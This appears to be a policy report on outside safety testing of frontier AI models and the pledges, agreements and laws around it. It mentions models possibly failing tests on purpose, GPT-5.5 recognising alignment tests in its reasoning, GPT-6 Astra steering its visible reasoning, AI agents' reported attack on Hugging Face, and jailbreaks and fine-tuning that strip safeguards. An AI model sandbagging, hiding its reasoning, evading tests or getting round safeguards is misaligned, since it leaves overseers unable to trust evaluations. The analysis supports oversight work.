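Test results have also been published for Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM models. The Future of Life Institute collected scores from HELM Safety, a set of tests run by Stanford researchers that covers violence, fraud, discrimination and other harms. On a scale where 1 is safest, Qwen3.6 Max Preview scored 0.98, slightly above the best American model in the comparison. GLM 5.1 scored 0.81, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.80 and Mistral Large 3 0.67. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, scores ranged from 0.40 for Mistral's model to 0.94 for GLM 5.1.

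Nothing in the index suggests that Alibaba or Z.ai took part in these tests. The researchers didn't need the companies' participation because they could send questions to a public model like any other user. Although Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests before release, it did very well on one conducted afterward.

However, these scores provide little evidence about severe risks. They mostly measure whether a model avoids harmful or biased answers, not what it could do if it didn't refuse. For example, a model can refuse nearly every request for help with a weapon and still be capable of explaining how to build one.

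### What downloadable weights change

That difference matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral often do. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further to remove its tendency to refuse. A high refusal score applies only to the model as the developer released it, not to altered copies.

Downloadable weights solve many of the problems that ARC Evals had with GPT-4. Outside testers have white-box access, meaning they can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and they can fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. They need no confidentiality agreement, have no deadline, and know they are testing the version the public has. They still can't see the training data or earlier checkpoints unless the developer publishes those too, and running a very large model costs money.

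But all of this becomes possible only after the model is released, so it can't stop the release. If testers find a dangerous ability in a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter or take the model offline, but it can't do either to copies on other people's computers. Testers can still warn users and governments, and their findings may change what the developer does with its next model.

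Testing before release therefore matters more for open weights, but it happens only if the developer invites someone. Developers that plan to publish a model's weights can still invite testers. Mistral invited red teamers, and OpenAI consulted outside assessors before it published the weights of gpt-oss. A preview like Mistral's also gives uninvited testers a few weeks to try the model while the developer can still change its mind about releasing the weights, although these testers can't retrain the model or examine its internals.

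### The Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France did not sign. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

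The text appears in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last condition may weaken the promise most, because a developer that has never let outsiders test its models before release could say that not allowing such tests is consistent with its existing practices.

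In another, much firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The authorities must have set or recognised those standards, so the promise means little in a country without such standards. The signatories also make the commitment for governments and companies together, without specifying which of them has to arrange the evaluation.

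The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might include red-teaming methods and stress-test results. The Seoul text had no such plan. A common format would make it easier to compare a Mistral model with an OpenAI one, but the signatories set no date and didn't say who decides which findings are sensitive.

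Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of openness. They don't promise any particular test before publishing weights. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) as the first signatories. By the next day, the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine remaining companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

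Neither the US nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer signed, not even Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul. Of the seven non-US companies among the original Seoul signatories, only Cohere and Mistral signed again in Paris. Google and Meta also did not sign, six weeks after they had signed the White House accord. Both had already let outsiders test their latest models before release, according to the Future of Life Institute, so their absence from the list is weak evidence about their testing practices.

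## Government access agreements and legal duties to be tested

The pledges companies made at the White House, in Seoul and in Paris gave no outsider a right to see a model before its release.

An access agreement gives a particular tester something close to a right of access. If a developer agrees to share its models with a government institute, for example, the institute can cite the agreement when a model doesn't arrive. But the developer signs voluntarily and may be free to withdraw. A legal duty binds even companies that never agreed to it, and a regulator can seek a fine for a breach.

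A tester who can insist on a test may not be able to make the company act on the result. For example, a law might require a company to hire an auditor every year but still let it ignore the auditor's advice.

### Access agreements in Britain and the United States

At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test their models before release. UK AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that basis before Anthropic launched it in June 2024, but the institute depended on developers' cooperation. The experts who drafted the EU's safety rules for advanced models wrote that UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce", in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the rules, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also held UK AISI up as an example for using headhunters, high pay and fast hiring to recruit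 experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but such documents usually create no legal obligations.

The US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The memoranda provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. It did not announce any power to delay a launch, so the companies remained free to release a model regardless of the test results.

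After the institute became CAISI in 2025, it renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these cover testing before and after release, as well as research. Their stated purposes include "voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The government had kept its early access to new models, but it now also wanted to use that access to compare the United States with its rivals, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

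In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to establish federal reviews of new frontier models. ArcaMax reported that these reviews would also be voluntary. The order did not make the access agreements a legal duty. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saw the order as a shift towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least where national security is concerned.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

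In one of their joint tests, the British and American institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They published their findings in some detail four weeks later. The tests covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with earlier ones, including OpenAI's o1-preview.

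The American institute gave the model practical biology research questions. The model did worse than human experts on most of them, but with access to biologists' software it beat the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The institute also gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

The results on safeguards were worse. The testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and in most cases obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The American institute noted that other researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

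The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources, and that their findings were not a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. That caution seems right. The comparisons are good evidence that the upgrade did not greatly improve the model's cyber skills, but much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker with more time could do with it. The jailbreaks gave Anthropic a reason to improve its safeguards, but little reason to hold back this model in particular while its competitors had the same problem. The findings became public a month after the model went on sale.

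### What governments add, and what they keep quiet

A nonprofit may want to know whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, but the people who know the answer aren't allowed to share it. The nonprofit can use stand-in tests, which the EU's drafters call "proxy evaluations for classified materials", but it can't check them against the classified information. CAISI's agreements get around this by allowing testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part. These specialists also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

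Governments can probably also get developers to cooperate more easily than nonprofits can. A company that turns down CAISI disappoints a government that could regulate it and might buy its products, while turning down METR may bring some bad publicity. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI models with some or all safeguards removed. Nonprofits sometimes get such models too, so this is a difference of degree.

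By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. CAISI did not name the models or give any results when it announced this total. METR publishes its reports, though there are far fewer of them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because details could help an attacker and a company would be reluctant to share an unreleased model with a tester who might reveal it to competitors. But a government can also have its own reasons for secrecy. For example, its intelligence agencies may want to use a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The public has to trust that officials would act on an alarming finding, and under a voluntary agreement officials can only ask the company to act.

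### Three attempts at a legal duty

Lawmakers in Europe, Illinois and Washington have tried to give outside testing a firmer basis. Their texts differ in legal force and in what outside testers would examine.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code linked to binding law | Signed in July 2026; audits start in January 2028 | Bill; in a House committee in September 2026 |
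| Companies covered | Signatories with the most advanced models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending |
| What outsiders examine | The model | Compliance with the law and the company's own safety framework | Compliance, plus the adequacy of safeguards at the largest companies |
| When | Before the model goes on the EU market | Every year | Every year for compliance; at least every six months for adequacy |

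### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but it doesn't require outsiders to do this. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. It may therefore avoid the duty to bring in outside evaluators if it can persuade the Commission that its own approach is good enough. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

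Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test a model for each of the Code's "systemic risks". Four of these apply to every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluators need experience in the subject and in testing models, and they must protect confidential information. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

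Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was on the market before the Code or has gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might well meet these conditions, but a new flagship usually shouldn't, because companies build flagships to score higher. However, the company makes the comparison itself and may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.

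The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators. The company must start looking early, for instance with a public call for applications, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This keeps a shortage of testers from blocking launches. But the company also decides how much weight to give the uncertainty, and it has an interest in giving it little.

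Evaluators have no veto. The company judges whether the risks are acceptable and may go ahead only if it concludes that they are. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining the decision, including whether and how the evaluators' input affected it. This reporting duty goes well beyond anything in the Seoul or White House pledges.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can tell a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover companies that never signed the Code.

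How well the Commission can use these powers depends partly on its staff. When the Code came out in July 2025, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and change how it hired. They warned that otherwise much of the world's best technical talent would go to places like UK AISI. Britain was better at attracting people who knew how to test models, although it lacked the EU's legal authority.

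### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had similar safety laws, but without an audit requirement. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reported that Illinois legislators passed the bill almost unanimously. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audit requirement starts a year later.

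The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Every year, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the related reporting requirements.

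The auditor doesn't have to test a model. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess its risks, but the company can decide how much outside testing to promise. In policies quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic calls for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with them "when available and feasible". If a company kept such wording and had no model tested by outsiders for a year, an auditor might still find that it had complied.

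The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions, though it may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

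A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, so an auditor who documents the breach may give the attorney general evidence for a case. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that are hard to break.

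TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements because no national standards exist, the radio station Rewind 93.5 reported. The criticism is fair. Auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but researchers have yet to agree on what makes an AI audit effective, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company. The lack of standards is a weaker argument against having audits at all, since auditors may not develop standards until companies have to hire them. Legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

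### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would go further, with two levels of outside review. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

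These verifiers would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether it follows its own rules. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who found a real chance of catastrophe could still pass a model if its expected benefits were large enough. Weighing the two is much harder than checking whether a company followed its framework, and there is no agreed way to do it.

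At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the report first. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about any recommended fixes. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

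If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to about 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison. The verifier couldn't stop a model itself, but it could report to an official with that power, whereas ARC Evals could only tell OpenAI what it had found about GPT-4.

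The bill is less clear about problems that fall short of an imminent catastrophe, as most will. It would make companies respond to recommendations, but it leaves Commerce to write the rules on when they must carry them out. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a requirement to fix deficiencies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported her view and OpenAI's support for the bill.

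The companies would still hire the verifiers, giving them a reason to be lenient. To counter this, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and that the company had failed to make the recommended fixes, which gives it a good reason to record problems in writing. But injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier might lose its licence without having to pay damages.

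The bill also defines serious incidents more broadly than current state law. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face because the law covers only a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Illinois has similar limits. The federal definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model, so it would probably have covered the attack and given the government grounds to order an assessment.

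A federal bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, and Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals in late November. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reads the bill as overriding new state laws, but the wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether that would include an audit requirement Illinois has already enacted. Illinois has partly prepared for this possibility by letting developers comply through a federal standard, if the state recognises it as equivalent and it includes an independent audit at least as strict.

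## Whether external testing became a norm

External testing of AI models would be a norm if most developers did it, expected it of one another, and had to explain themselves when they skipped it. Such a norm could spread without a law. No law makes American newspapers correct their mistakes, for example, but most do, other newspapers expect it, and an editor who refuses has to explain why.

Nearly all the evidence concerns each company's most capable model at the time, so a company can look diligent while releasing smaller models that no outsider has tested.

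### How many developers do it

By November 2026, METR had made twelve evaluation reports with developers. Nine cover OpenAI's models and five cover Anthropic's, including two that cover both. METR published the first, on GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023 and the second, on GPT-4o, almost seventeen months later, in August 2024. It published three of these reports in 2024, six in 2025 and two in the first eleven months of 2026.

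The long gap, which includes the first White House pledges, the British summit and the Seoul summit, suggests that the early pledges did not make testing routine. By the spring of 2024, the leading developers had disclosed only one recent case of giving an unreleased model to an organisation that specialised in testing for dangerous capabilities, when Google DeepMind gave UK AISI limited access. Google also let a mixed group of outsiders test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice.

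Later gaps in METR's list are less informative. The list has no partnership report on a Claude model between April 2025 and September 2026, but METR worked with Anthropic in other ways during that time, including on its first Frontier Risk Report. METR also says xAI has given it access and computing credits, though it lists no report on xAI's Grok models. The list covers only one kind of work by one evaluator, so it is weak evidence of how many developers use outside testers of any kind.

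A better measure of the norm is whether a developer can name an outsider who tested its flagship model before release. The Future of Life Institute collected this information from system cards and company survey responses for its safety index in late 2025 and again in mid-2026. The table shows its findings for the five American developers in the index.

| Developer | Outside testers, late 2025 | Outside testers, mid-2026 |
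|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine named, including METR, Apollo, UK AISI and CAISI | GPT-5.5: five named, including Apollo, UK AISI and CAISI |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK AISI and Apollo | Claude Opus 4.7: UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: several, none named | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Meta | Llama 4: no mention of any | Muse Spark: eight named, including Apollo and SecureBio |
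| xAI | Grok 4: told the institute it had used some, named none | Grok 4.1: none specified |

Two of the five developers named their testers in 2025, and four did in 2026. That is progress, although counting names is a crude way to measure it. Four of the eight firms Meta named did biosecurity work that included helping to model threats, design experiments and interpret results, which is closer to consulting than to independent testing. One of the nine testers OpenAI named was the red team of Microsoft, its largest investor. Apollo's list of system cards that include its findings has no entry for Google, so Google probably named Apollo to the institute but not in its model card.

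Meta's change is the most interesting because Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and so hadn't promised the EU that it would use outside evaluators. Pressure from its peers may have influenced the company. But the AI Act applies to Meta even though it didn't sign the Code, and the Future of Life Institute observed that several companies were adding detail to their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

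Most of the leading American developers have outsiders test their flagship models, but only four of the nine companies in the 2026 index do. The institute found no outside testing before release at the Chinese developers or at Mistral. This was a step back for Z.ai, which told the institute in 2025 that an academy under China's industry ministry had evaluated an earlier model.

The developers also differ in how much they tell readers about the tests. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) gave Apollo's work a single paragraph, reporting that the model scored lower than o1 but higher than GPT-4o on tests of scheming. OpenAI wrote more about METR, which had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days and estimated the model's time horizon at about 30 minutes. It also included a warning that capability tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances about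 safety. Readers can judge from these details roughly what the testing was worth, which they can't do when a company writes only that "third parties" took part.

### Scoring the companies

Two groups of researchers have tried to score this kind of record. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that made the pledges in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

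A company earned the point for external red teaming if it described an organised exercise with independent experts, separate from its internal red teaming. A bug bounty didn't count. Eight of the sixteen companies earned it: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering all the risks in the pledge, which range from biological weapons and self-replication to discrimination. The average score for red teaming was 35%, compared with 53% for the pledges as a whole.

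That is a poor result for the first promise on the list, seventeen months after the first companies made it. Some of the companies that failed may have used outside testers without saying so publicly. Amazon, for example, described red teaming by its own staff, and the researchers found no mention of outside testers.

Passing didn't require much either. Anthropic earned its point for working with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming contest, both of which it had documented in 2023. A yes-or-no item can't distinguish this from months of testing the newest model, or show whether a company will do the same for its next release. Meta also earned the point, but the following year it released Llama 4 without mentioning any outside testing.

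The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. For the 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. External testing before release is one of six indicators for risk assessment, which also include bug bounties and the company's own dangerous-capability evaluations. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed.

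These grades are a poor measure of outside testing because they also cover internal testing, and strong internal testing can make up for weak outside testing. Meta named more outside firms than any other company and got a D+, while Anthropic named one and got a C+. The reviewers noted Anthropic's "minimal external footprint", but one of them also credited the company's own evaluations of scheming and automated AI research.

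The institute also looked for evidence that outsiders had checked the companies' own evaluations, and entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. That seems too harsh on Anthropic, because METR had reviewed its Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6 a few months before. The review probably didn't count because the index assessed one flagship model per company, and Anthropic's was by then Opus 4.7. The institute concedes more generally that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

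Despite these flaws, both studies place OpenAI, Anthropic and Google near the top and find that outside scrutiny is much rarer among the companies below them.

### What developers expect of one another

Expectations are harder to observe than tests, but one place to look for them is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Wang and colleagues found that these six members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. It also helped pay for a controlled trial by an outside laboratory, Panoplia, which tested whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices do better at biological lab work.

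The members' high scores may not be due to membership, since large companies with big safety teams are more likely both to join such a body and to document what they do. The difference between members and other companies is smaller on external red teaming. Four of the six members earned the point, as did four of the ten other companies. Amazon and Microsoft, the remaining two members, did not, so if the members expected outside testing of one another in 2024, not all of them showed that they had done it.

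The events of September 2026 are better evidence of a norm. When Amodei promised inside evaluators, Altman made a similar promise the same day. He was under no legal pressure to do so, but silence would presumably have looked bad. The six signatories of the White House Accord also made their promises in front of one another, but they did so at a president's invitation, so it isn't clear how much they wanted one another to accept outside scrutiny and how much they were obliging the government.

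Companies also use their competitors as a reason to do less. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the leading developers for weakening earlier promises to pause if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making the promise depend on what rivals do. They noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. These clauses concern safeguards and pauses, not outside testing, but they show what happens when companies don't treat a practice as a norm. If one company abandons the practice, the others are free to follow instead of criticising that company.

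The leading American AI companies therefore expect external testing, but the good evidence for this is only a few months old. That evidence is also more about evaluators inside a company and audits of its controls than about the kind of test ARC Evals ran on GPT-4.

### Late, silent and missing reports

OpenAI appears to have broken the norm with GPT-4o. It launched the model on 13 May 2024 and published the system card in August. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with Claude and spot-checked, reports that red teamers worked on the model from early March until late June, so some were still testing it more than a month after its public release. METR's report came out on 7 August.

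The public had to wait almost three months to learn what outsiders had found, and the delay seems to have done OpenAI little harm. Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for red teaming and their highest overall score, 83%, though their criteria don't cover the timing of a report.

Meta's silence about Llama 4 also had no obvious consequences. Meta ranked sixth in the Future of Life Institute's index in late 2025 and fourth in mid-2026, after it named the outside firms that worked on Muse Spark. The low ranking may have encouraged Meta to do better, which would count as a consequence, though a very small one for a company of its size.

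xAI's record is worse. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks and had access to a version without safeguards. As described, those terms were more generous than any OpenAI gave for GPT-5. But xAI didn't name the testers, so nobody could ask them whether this was true or what they had found. It specified no outside testing in its model card for Grok 4.1, and in 2026 it didn't answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index's first edition.

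xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the institute's ranking, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. The grade covers 37 indicators, including the use of Grok to make sexualised images of real people, so it is impossible to say how much the lack of external testers contributed to the drop. Having no external testers did not keep xAI out of CAISI's access agreements or the White House Accord.

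Chinese developers usually release models without publishing safety test results. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match only 31 of them to a published safety result, and only nine of those had a result available by launch. These figures include the companies' own tests, so published results from outside tests must be at least as rare. They also cover every release, so the share with results is lower than it would be for flagship models alone. The companies may have run tests privately, but a developer in this group that publishes nothing is doing what its competitors do and has no reason to be embarrassed.

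Companies sometimes did explain an omission. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused attacks that red teamers had devised against two earlier systems instead of running a new round of human red teaming. It explained in the system card that models had not yet learned to withstand the old attacks. Its results support this, since GPT-4.5 avoided an unsafe answer only 51% of the time on one set of attacks and 46% on the other. Anthropic also published Apollo's reasons for not assessing Opus 4.6.

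However, these companies already disclose the most, and they chose to explain. Nobody required Meta to account for Llama 4 or xAI for Grok 4.1. American state laws will narrow this gap a little. According to the Future of Life Institute, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, including how far third-party evaluators were involved. This duty is firmer than the similar promise in the Seoul commitments, but under both, a company that used no outside evaluators doesn't have to say why.

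The leading companies have made it customary to have some outsider test their models, but they remain free to choose which one and can drop one tester while keeping others. METR reported on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but has no report on GPT-5.5, and Apollo does not appear among the testers of Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both still had outside testers.

Only one of the three conditions for a norm, frequency, is clearly met, and only among the American leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had outsiders test their main models fairly regularly since 2024. Meta's record is continuous only from 2026, and xAI's can't be checked. Since September 2026, developers have begun to expect outside scrutiny of one another, at least in public. No developer outside the reach of the new state laws has to explain a lapse, even in part. The Accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire an auditor,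 and any that miss the deadline will soon provide another case of whether developers explain a lapse or are asked to.

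## Access: what testers can see and for how long

Outside testers might get a month with a model's safeguards off, or three days with the version customers use. The developer can truthfully say in either case that outsiders tested its model, but the testers could conclude far more in the first. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Testers also need enough computing power to use that access.

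### The version and its safeguards

A test result applies to the version the tester had. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own external red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI couldn't confirm this because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

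Testing only the final version, by contrast, can miss earlier problems. Apollo Research argues that it could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and also run classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. A tester who can't switch off these safeguards may mistake a blocked answer for a lack of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations had this problem with Claude Fable 5 after its release. The model refused some of their test prompts, and others went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a low score could have reflected the safeguards or the wrong model.

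Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It matters most when users or thieves could do the same.

### One biological question, three tests

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a novice solve the laboratory problems in making a dangerous pathogen. She writes troubleshooting questions and asks the model once with its safeguards on, once with them off, and once after fine-tuning. She gets no useful help each time.

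When a model with its safeguards on refuses a tester's requests, she can conclude that people who ask the public product in the same ways won't get help. The model may still be able to answer, and someone with a better jailbreak might get those answers.

With the safeguards off, the model tries to answer and gets the questions wrong. Refusals no longer explain the failure, so the tester has some evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. But her prompts or tools may have been poor, or the model may have failed on purpose.

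She then fine-tunes the model on similar but harmless laboratory problems, and it still fails. This is the best evidence of the three that the model lacks the ability, because an attacker with similar data and skill would probably fail too, though one with better data might succeed. She also has to check that the model still does well on ordinary biology, since clumsy fine-tuning can damage it.

The first result may be enough to support a claim about ordinary users of a model hosted on the company's own servers. If the company plans to publish the weights, only the third result comes close to enough.

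Testers need less access to support a high score than a low one, because correct answers usually show that the model has the ability being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio tested a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. Excluding questions it refused, the pre-release version scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

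Leaving out refusals can change a score considerably. On OpenAI's test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48% with refusals included and 63% with them left out. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong if those were the most sensitive ones. Testing a helpful-only version makes this assumption unnecessary, though that version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

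### Reasoning and internals

Testers who can read a model's reasoning can often tell why it gave an answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. None of the comparison runs showed such signs. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers, which were reassuring on their own. METR and Apollo have had this access in OpenAI's evaluations since GPT-5.

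Visible reasoning may be getting less reliable as evidence. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to think about anything except the question, the model wrote in its reasoning about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. When its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), Astra followed such instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

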